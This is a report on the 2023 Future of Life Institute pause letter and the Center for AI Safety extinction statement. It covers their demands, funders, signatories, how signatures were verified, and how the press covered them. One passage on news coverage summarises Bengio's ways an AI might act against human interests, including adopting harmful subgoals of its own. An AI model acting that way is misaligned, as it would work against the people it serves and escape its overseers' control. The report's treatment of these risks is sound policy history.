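# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and Extinction Statement: From Public Advocacy to Government Access

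## The two statements and the situation in spring 2023

In spring 2023, two American non-profit organisations each published a short public warning about artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, dated 22 March, that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The names used in this report come from FLI, which later called its text the "pause letter", and from CAIS, which headed its press release "AI Extinction Statement".

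By early November 2023, representatives of 28 governments had met at Bletchley Park, in England, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was among about a hundred people invited. The introduction to FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) credits the letter with starting a worldwide conversation that reached legislatures and summits. FLI was judging its own work, however, and much else happened in those months, starting with the AI laboratories' own products.

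### After ChatGPT

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, which enables it to answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. It had a million users within about five days. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. revolution is here* that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated it had more than 100 million monthly users after little more than two months. TikTok took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram about two and a half years. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Google reportedly treated the chatbot's popularity as a "code red" and reduced bureaucracy to speed up its own products, while the Chinese search company Baidu prepared a rival.

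OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the release as the latest move in an increasingly heated competition among technology companies. Outsiders could easily grasp the improvement, because OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. The company admitted in the same announcement that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors, and that users could still bypass its safeguards.

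In that announcement, OpenAI's engineers reported that they had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in prediction, by extrapolating from models that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. This bears directly on the letter because it meant a laboratory could know in advance roughly how well a larger model would predict text without knowing everything the model would be able to do.

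### What the pause letter asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described AI laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the news with propaganda. FLI argued that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and FLI replied, "That point is now."

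FLI's central demand was an immediate pause of at least six months on training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors". If the laboratories did not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the total amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold, though FLI did not specify one. It said the pause would not affect most AI research or any systems already on the market, since only a few companies could train models of that size.

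The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write a common set of safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols were to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that FLI took from criminal law and that no regulator had applied to software of this kind. FLI also asked that developers build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter, but objected in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that this burden of proof came close to a ban. The objection has force, because few technologies with wide social effects could have met such a test in advance, and the requirement, taken literally, implied a pause much longer than six months.

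FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

- new regulatory authorities with AI as their sole concern;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic and of tracing leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
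- public funding for technical research on AI safety;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

None of the letter's policy proposals included a budget, a statute or a date, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published separate policy recommendations soon afterwards. FLI accepted that the proposals would take longer than six months to carry out and hoped that the pause would "channel the political will" for them.

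FLI believed that the competing laboratories would like a pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. As precedent it pointed to the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them. Mowshowitz expected six months without large training runs to have almost no direct effect on the pace of progress, because companies could keep collecting data and refining their methods. He valued the pause as practice, because laboratories that had stopped together once might manage to do so again when more depended on it.

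### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for much less than the pause letter. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

In a short preamble, CAIS wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were increasingly discussing the risks of AI, but that people could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted to remove that obstacle, open up discussion, and create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who worries in private, and even suspects that colleagues worry too, may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A public list of names makes it easier to speak up, because each reader can assume that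 everyone else has seen it.

The pause letter calls for a specific action, while the extinction statement describes a priority without naming a remedy. Observers can check whether a laboratory paused, but the extinction statement contains no requirement that a laboratory could meet or break. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), spoke of guardrails, institutions and an effort equal to the one against nuclear war in the organization's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but he proposed no particular law or agency. A company head could therefore sign the statement and continue training the next model. The signatories included the heads of three of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of them appears among the prominent signatories whom FLI listed under the pause letter.

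The two statements also cover different risks. FLI's letter lists propaganda and unemployment alongside the loss of human control, and its body does not use the word "extinction". Mowshowitz thought FLI had combined these risks deliberately, since a halt to training was the one available step that would help with both kinds of danger, but he still regretted the choice because the two call for very different remedies. The only AI risk named in the CAIS statement is extinction, though CAIS's press release also mentions present harms such as misinformation and malicious use.

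### The two organisations

FLI was founded in 2014. In 2023 its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its executive director was Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. FLI works on AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and autonomous weapons through policy advice, public outreach, storytelling about possible futures, and grants. In 2015 it circulated an open letter on AI safety that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed, but that letter called for research rather than a halt.

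Musk also paid for FLI's first grant programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page. FLI's largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His 2021 gift greatly increased its revenue, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile puts at about $480,000 in 2020 and almost $550 million in 2021. Other accounts value the gift, which was in cryptocurrency, at about $665 million, presumably because the currency's price moved. FLI states that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has both given money to FLI and served on its board since the beginning.

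CAIS is a smaller body in San Francisco, run by Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded it with Oliver Zhang. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page lists three kinds of work: research, "field-building" (fellowships, courses and computing power for other researchers) and advocacy. Its best-documented backer is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records an award of $5.16 million in November 2022. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, records another of about $4 million in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement. Both grants were for general support, and neither description mentions a public statement. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended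 a final $1.87 million as an "exit grant", enough for roughly a year of operations.

Because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had an endowment, it could run a controversial campaign more easily than an organisation that had to apply for grants every year. FLI also had a small financial link to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), to which it lists a grant of $22,000 in 2023.

### Inside game and outside game

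Both organisations cite existential risk to justify their work, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's future. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, but mass unemployment would not unless it led to one of these outcomes.

People who want governments to act on such a risk can apply pressure from outside through letters, media work and protest (the "outside game"). They can also seek influence through advice, meetings, secondments and posts within government (the "inside game"). Many organisations do both. FLI wrote the pause letter, but it also had a policy team working on the European Union's AI Act, and in 2023 it gave $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works with governments on extreme risks.

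Policy access is narrower than influence. A person or organisation has policy access when policymakers meet or consult them, call them as witnesses, or invite or appoint them. In October 2023, for example, Tegmark addressed a forum on AI in the US Senate and recommended, among other things, a central federal agency for AI and legal liability for the developers of advanced systems. The invitation gave him access, but an advocate may have plenty of access without any of their recommendations becoming policy.

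Before 2023 many people who worked on existential risk from AI had kept to research and private advice. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the fact that supporters of a slowdown were at last speaking openly, attributes their earlier reticence to fear of offending the wrong people and to the "unilateralist's curse". He does not say which people, but the AI companies are an obvious guess, since safety researchers worked in them and hoped to influence them. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. Suppose ten people could each publish a warning that would in fact do harm, for instance by turning the subject into a partisan quarrel, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it helpful. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. People who accept this reasoning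 wait for their colleagues to agree before they act, which can keep the whole group silent.

A third worry was that loud warnings would advertise the products. FLI heard this objection often enough that it answered it in its FAQ.

The evidence on motives is limited. Mowshowitz was one sympathetic observer writing shortly after the event, although the preamble to the extinction statement, which mentions the difficulty of speaking up, is consistent with his account. The restraint was also not universal, since FLI had campaigned publicly against autonomous weapons for years, including with a widely seen short film in 2017. But a public demand that the leading laboratories stop training their best models was different because it set FLI against companies whose cooperation other safety researchers wanted.

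### Timeline, March to November 2023

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most people heard of it later. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, and someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended. Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March.

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March:** FLI's printed date for the pause letter.
- **29 March:** The pause letter is in the news, with more than 1,100 signatories.
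- **29 March:** The British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- **5 May:** FLI counts 27,565 signatures.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman testifies before a subcommittee of the US Senate.
- **30 May:** CAIS publishes the extinction statement.
- **7 June:** The British government announces a summit on AI safety.
- **18 July:** The United Nations Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
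- **21 July:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **September:** FLI publishes its recommendations for the British summit.
- **24 October:** Tegmark addresses the Senate's AI Insight Forum.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November:** Representatives of 28 countries meet at Bletchley Park.

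## Who signed, how they were recruited and what a signature meant

Few people who read about either text in 2023 could judge whether a language model might lead to human extinction, but most could recognise a professorship, a famous company or a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. FLI and CAIS both relied on this and collected well-known names privately before they sought publicity. FLI also let anyone sign its letter, while CAIS published a much shorter list of people whose signatures it had confirmed.

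### Inviting the first signatories of the pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations that work on AI. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had won the Turing Award for research on neural networks. Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to FLI, the other signatories took no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. They could accept or refuse the text but not amend it.

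*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories by two young computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry and had their signatures weeks before publishing the letter. It argues that these expert signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director of an AI institute at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he had thought both the request and the reasons for it wrong, but he saw that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact. His answer suggests that the early names also helped to draw in experts whom the text alone would not have persuaded.

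Early news reports also focused on who had signed. On 29 March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) named signatories whom FLI described as confirmed. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, singled out Bengio and the New York University researcher Gary Marcus from more than 1,000 signatories. Others included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Ian Hogarth, a British investor who soon afterwards chaired his government's AI taskforce.

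FLI changed the letter's wording before publishing it widely. An earlier version, quoted in at least one news report, described GPT-5 as already in training. Sam Altman denied that OpenAI was training it, and the claim is not in the published text. Experts who signed weeks in advance may have agreed to a slightly different letter from the published one, although it is unclear when FLI made the change.

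FLI also drew on the standing of researchers who had not agreed to endorse the letter, by citing their work in its footnotes. A citation can lend a text authority much as a signature does, but it does not require the researcher's permission. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that four experts whose research FLI had cited expressed concern about the letter.

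### False names and uncertain totals

Anyone could sign the pause letter through a form on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website. The embargoed text leaked before FLI was ready to publish, and people added false names, some of them maliciously. On 31 March FLI acknowledged the problem and said it had improved its process, but it vouched only for the signatories at the top of the list.

In a general description of its checks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that every signature it publishes has passed an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its vetting team. It calls signatories "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with them or they have said publicly that they signed. An email check alone shows only that someone controls an address, and a hoaxer can open one in a professor's name. People whose names were added to the pause letter by mistake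 can ask FLI for a correction.

Published totals for the letter differ widely. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatories, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000. In an FAQ first posted that day and later updated, the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which together would exceed the Reuters figure. The most likely explanation is that Reuters counted the names then visible on the website and Akhil counted everyone who had filled in the form.

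By 5 May FLI's count stood at 27,565, lower than its newsletter figure for March, as one would expect if staff were still working through a backlog and discarding false entries. But a few weeks later Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures. If their figure also covered everyone who had filled in the form, FLI had published little more than half of the signatures it received.

Later figures vary less. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), a press release from September, gives the total as more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". The institute's website showed 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly nine in ten of the names had arrived by early May 2023. About 30,000 is therefore the safest figure for the published list. The press release's description of the signatories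 is generous, however, because anyone could sign. The chief executives and professors counted by the institute would make up roughly a tenth of the total.

### A single sentence and a selected list

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement, which he thought would attract broader agreement than a longer letter. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that, for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated human extinction as a taboo subject and had feared for their careers if they raised it. His account helps explain the "obstacle" in CAIS's preamble, though it needs some caution because he was describing his own campaign.

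Akash Wasil, who helped draft the extinction statement while working on AI governance at CAIS, at first doubted that another open letter would achieve anything after FLI's. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, he recalls that CAIS had the wording before he left for Washington in May 2023. He saw the statement as one of about twenty projects and had only a rather vague idea of how it would help. He later came to consider it far more useful than most of his other work. His early doubts are evidence against the idea that CAIS planned the statement's later political effects from the start.

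*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed it. Dan Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or the remedies, and that a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their worries only in private.

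More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of its release. The Center for AI Safety verified them through email confirmation or personal contact, which was practical for a list that size. It also avoided the malicious entries that had embarrassed FLI in the first days of the pause letter.

CAIS's press release said the signatories included Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, as well as two co-authors of the standard textbook on deep learning and a co-author of the standard one on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. It described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. Readers who didn't recognize the names could still see that people who teach the subject were worried.

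Other signatories lent weight to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. As of October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's list included Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford; Allison Macfarlane, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; and Andy Weber, who had been responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon. They know what it takes to manage a catastrophic risk, but their expertise gives them no special insight into whether AI poses one. The statement depends on the AI researchers for that judgment.

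CAIS sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", though the labels are only a rough guide. They fit the careers of Hassabis and Amodei, who are listed as scientists, and Altman, who is listed as a notable figure. But CAIS also lists a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist and places the chair of Stanford's computer science department among the other figures. Counting the AI researchers who signed would require checking each entry.

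### Signatories of one text, both or neither

The table compares the two texts as their organisers published them. For the pause letter, the rows on laureates, company heads and politicians cover only the best-known signatories, because the full list has tens of thousands of names.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words, plus notes | 22 words |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, with work on a programme of regulation in parallel | That reducing extinction risk be a global priority, with no measure specified |
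| Verification | Open web form with email checks, filters and staff review; direct contact or a public declaration for "verified" names | Email confirmation or personal contact |
| Number at release | More than 1,000, according to Hendrix | More than 350, according to Roose |
| Number later | 31,810 in August 2026; other counts run from 27,565 to over 50,000 | Hundreds, without a running total |
| Turing laureates | Bengio | Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman at release; Joseph Sifakis also on the later list |
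| Company heads | Musk (Tesla and SpaceX), Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) | Altman (OpenAI), Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Amodei (Anthropic), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI), Mostaque |
| Serving politicians | None among the best-known names | Ted Lieu (US House of Representatives), Audrey Tang (Taiwan's digital minister), Lords Fairfax and Strathcarron (UK House of Lords) |

Bengio and Russell signed both texts, as did Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn of FLI. Mostaque also signed both, unlike most other heads of companies that build AI models. The two lists differed most in their signatories from the leading laboratories. Roose noted that few of these laboratories' staff had signed the pause letter. The extinction statement's signatories, as listed by the Center for AI Safety, include OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief technology officer, co-founders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and senior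 Microsoft executives. Their signatures made the warning harder to dismiss as technophobia, but also made critics suspicious of the companies' motives.

Bill Gates is the clearest case of someone who accepted the warning but rejected the proposed pause. In April 2023 he said he had not signed FLI's letter because he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges. He later signed the CAIS statement, which does not ask any group to pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He was not rejecting all pauses, but he too preferred the CAIS statement, which left the question open.

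Hinton still worked at Google when FLI published its letter, and his wish to speak more freely after he left plausibly explains why he did not sign. Hassabis and Amodei ran laboratories that the pause would have restricted, so their decision not to sign is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the technology was.

Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, signed neither text. Roose reported his absence from the CAIS list without giving a reason, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed, though a few of the company's employees did. LeCun's absence matters to the claim of expert consensus because only two of the three researchers who had shared the field's best-known prize endorsed the statement. Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, was also missing from the CAIS statement at its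 release. Sympathetic commentators guessed, without inside knowledge, that CAIS had not reached him or had preferred to avoid a controversial figure.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

The press paid close attention to Musk and Tegmark and very little to the hundreds of experts FLI had recruited. Struckman and Kupiec asked these signatories why they had signed, in a study they wrote for an MIT course and which was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, since messages from a shared domain were sure to arrive. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 per cent. Twenty-one signatories spoke to them in person or by call, and others answered through online forms. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active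 researchers, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed had expected one. More than a few participants thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who leads a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said that a person weighs up such a document and signs if the sentiment is right on average, which Struckman and Kupiec took to be the general view.

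Some participants did want the pause. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to step back and let everybody breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought it unsafe to build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a one per cent chance of human extinction would be reason enough to stop. But those who sympathised with a pause doubted it would happen.

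They signed because they hoped to influence developers, regulators or the public in other ways. Reiner thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics, did not expect a thousand signatures to achieve anything by themselves, but he wanted to attract the attention of regulators, from whom he expected a good deal. Perilli believed that no other method would have produced the same coverage. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with public attention to the risks and to proposals for regulation, even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued the letter as a public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

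All the participants thought that companies were developing AI too fast, but they worried about different consequences. Most mentioned job losses. Others talked about propaganda, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, the power of a few companies, or the treatment of the poorly paid workers who label data and moderate content. Vardi thought that people should deal with present dangers, whether or not doomsday was coming. Their proposals varied just as much. Perilli wanted outside scrutiny of training data but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Rosman would have restricted public access to the largest models. Vardi and the MIT researcher Phillip Isola suggested, with varying degrees of certainty, controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

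Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and consisted of people who had signed early and chose to reply. MIT is over-represented, and researchers who refused to sign are missing. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, but so may the most committed. Most of the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, after a month had passed without a pause, so signatories may have remembered their expectations as more realistic than they had been.

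The study therefore cannot establish what share of the signatories expected a pause, let alone what the other 30,000 thought. It does show, through a few clear examples, that some of the experts who gave the letter its authority disagreed with much of it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged such disagreement within days of publishing the letter, writing that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that full consensus on such difficult questions was impossible.

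### Specific demands and broad coalitions

FLI's detailed letter has about 30,000 signatories and CAIS's single sentence has only hundreds, because FLI let the general public sign and CAIS did not. The vaguer wording of the CAIS statement affected the kinds of people who signed. They included the heads of three leading laboratories, several serving politicians and Gates, whom CAIS could hardly have recruited with a sentence that called for a pause.

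Some people will sign a long letter only if they accept every sentence, so each added demand loses the organiser some signatures. Others sign if they agree with the letter on balance, as Rosman did. The study suggests that many of the invited experts did the same, which allowed FLI to include a long list of demands without losing their signatures. But it also made those signatures hard to interpret. Vardi's signature does not show which lines of the letter he endorsed, and a legislator who took it as a vote for a six-month halt would have been wrong about his main reason for signing.

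Company heads could not treat the pause as one point among many, because it would have stopped their own work. A professor who trained no large models risked little beyond some reputation by signing the same demand. This difference in what people stood to lose explains the pattern of signatures better than a difference in belief does, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a warning about extinction two months later.

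A signature on the CAIS sentence is easier to interpret because the sentence makes only one claim. Still, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one per cent and another who puts it at fifty could both sign in good faith. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* observed that the sentence did not specify how severe the risks were or who should be responsible for reducing them. Tegmark, who wanted the laboratories to stop, and Altman, who wanted government licences for the largest models, therefore appear on the same list. Their agreement could help an official decide whether to take the subject seriously, but an official drafting a law would have found that they disagreed about halting training.

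A short statement that FLI published in 2025 complicates the trade-off. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every respect, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The demand is at least as drastic as a six-month pause, yet the statement had more than 134,000 signatures by August 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Brevity may therefore matter as much as vagueness, since a short text gives people less to object to. Public concern may also have grown in the two years between the texts. And the 2025 ban would have applied to systems that nobody had yet built, whereas the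 pause would have delayed the next large model at each leading laboratory.

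## How the statements reached mainstream news and public opinion

Most people learned of the two texts through news reports, which named only a handful of signatories and reduced the argument to a sentence or two. This left out much of the pause letter but almost none of the extinction statement, which was short enough for a newspaper to print in full.

### The pause letter, from 29 March

The letter was easy to report because it had Elon Musk's signature, more than 1,000 signatories and a demand that readers could follow without knowing how a language model works. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), which surveys the British press, quotes a Financial Times passage from 1 April that described "more than a thousand eminent individuals" calling for a six-month moratorium. That same month the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the letter. Its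 question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders, a pause of at least six months and "profound risks to society and humanity", but left out the letter's programme of audits, liability and new regulators and did not specify any of the risks. This description was probably close to what an ordinary reader knew about the letter.

Will Jones, writing in FLI's newsletter, listed the New York Times, Fox, Time, NBC, Vox, the Financial Times and The Economist among the outlets that had covered or debated the letter. These outlets span the political spectrum, but the list doesn't show how prominent or favorable their coverage was, and FLI compiled it to show supporters its own success. Some of the expert signatories also appeared on television, including Stuart Russell, who explained on CNN why he wanted experiments paused, and Gary Marcus, who spoke on CNBC.

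On 29 March, Time also published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for two decades. He argued that AI threatened humanity's survival and that developers should shut the work down altogether. Some readers who connected the pause letter with extinction that week may have got the idea from his essay, since the body of the letter does not mention extinction.

### Hinton leaves Google

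At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology he had helped invent. By 2 May, The Independent was reporting his fears of an existential risk.

Nerlich found that British newspapers had been writing about AI and existential risk since 2007. For most of that time they had quoted people from outside the field, including the cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and, increasingly from 2015, Musk. Some tabloids called Rees's Cambridge research centre the centre for Terminator studies. Hinton, by contrast, had spent his career developing the kind of neural network that chatbots are built on. He had also resigned from his job, which gave newspapers a specific event to report rather than a long-standing worry.

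AI risk stayed in the news throughout May. Sam Altman testified in the Senate on 16 May, and the next day Reuters published a poll on whether AI threatened civilisation. On 26 May, four days before CAIS published its statement, Fortune (2023) wrote that concerns about existential risk were "becoming harder to ignore". It cited Hinton and a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which about half the respondents saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome and a quarter put the chance at zero.

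### Three words in the headlines

Reporters treated the extinction statement as part of a continuing story. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) introduced it as "yet another warning" and then mentioned the pause letter. The Bulletin, the Guardian, the Washington Post and DW all printed the one-sentence statement in full.

Four news outlets took the phrase "risk of extinction" from the statement for their headlines. The New York Times ran Roose's report under *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, DW had *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, and the Guardian had *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023). The Washington Post's version, as given in an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of its report, was *AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’ on Par with Nukes, Tech Leaders Say*. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS told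 Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that the choice of "extinction" over "existential risk" was deliberate, because people understand "existential risk" in many ways.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had less control over who appeared to be speaking. Its press release had a headline beginning "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named the Turing laureates before the company heads. None of the four news headlines mentions scientists. Three attribute the warning to industry leaders, tech leaders or executives, and the Guardian's attributes it to experts. This is probably because it is more unusual for a manufacturer to call his own product deadly than for a professor to worry about it. The Post's report described the statement as part of a chorus of alarms "raised by the very people creating the technology".

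Press coverage also slightly changed the comparison with nuclear war. CAIS's statement called for the world to give similar priority to reducing three risks. The Post's phrase "on par with nukes", like "on scale with nuclear war" in CAIS's own headline, equates the dangers themselves. Someone could want governments to work on all three risks and still think nuclear war is by far the most likely disaster.

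The extinction statement did not explain how AI might kill everyone, so reporters had to look elsewhere, and often used material from CAIS's website. DW used a CAIS newsletter about Yoshua Bengio's views. Bengio described four ways an AI might come to act against human interests: a malicious person could instruct it to, its designers could specify its goal badly, it could adopt harmful subgoals of its own, or competition could favour selfish systems, as evolution does among animals. According to Nerlich, BBC News used a different CAIS list, which covered weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power and human dependence on machines. Some of the reporting about "extinction" therefore dealt with much more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation, which would not by itself wipe out humanity.

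Journalists soon began to discuss how to cover the subject. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), published on 7 June, is an interview with John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin, about AI "as an existential story". Even critics who deplored the theme agreed that it had gained wide attention. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile retrospective, calls human extinction from AI an "extreme ideology" and counts it among the year's most prominent trends.

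### Counting articles and searches

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), the largest content analysis of the period, documents how AI news changed but provides little evidence of what either text contributed. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT. They came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

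Ryazanov and colleagues then used software that labels words by the kind of situation they evoke. The verb "warn", for example, is labelled as a warning. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels in sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT to 44.8 per cent after it. Multiplying these shares by the average number of articles per month gives roughly 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and 377 after it. Most of the increase came from the growth of AI news, since the share rose by only about a fifth.

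Two annotators also read 400 of the danger-related sentences. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and afterwards in about two-thirds. Much of this came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams, but broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled too, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. One would expect this kind of vague alarm in coverage of the pause letter and of Hinton.

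Ryazanov and colleagues split their articles at 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, so their comparison can't separate the letter's effect from that of GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google or half a year of ordinary chatbot news. Their collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after CAIS published its statement, so the statement can hardly have affected the figures. They make no causal claim, even about ChatGPT.

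Nerlich searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that contained both "existential risk" and a reference to AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with interest picking up from around 2017. Her totals show that the topic was well known before 2023, but she does not give separate counts for before and after the letter or the statement. Her search also missed articles that used "extinction", the word CAIS chose, but not "existential risk".

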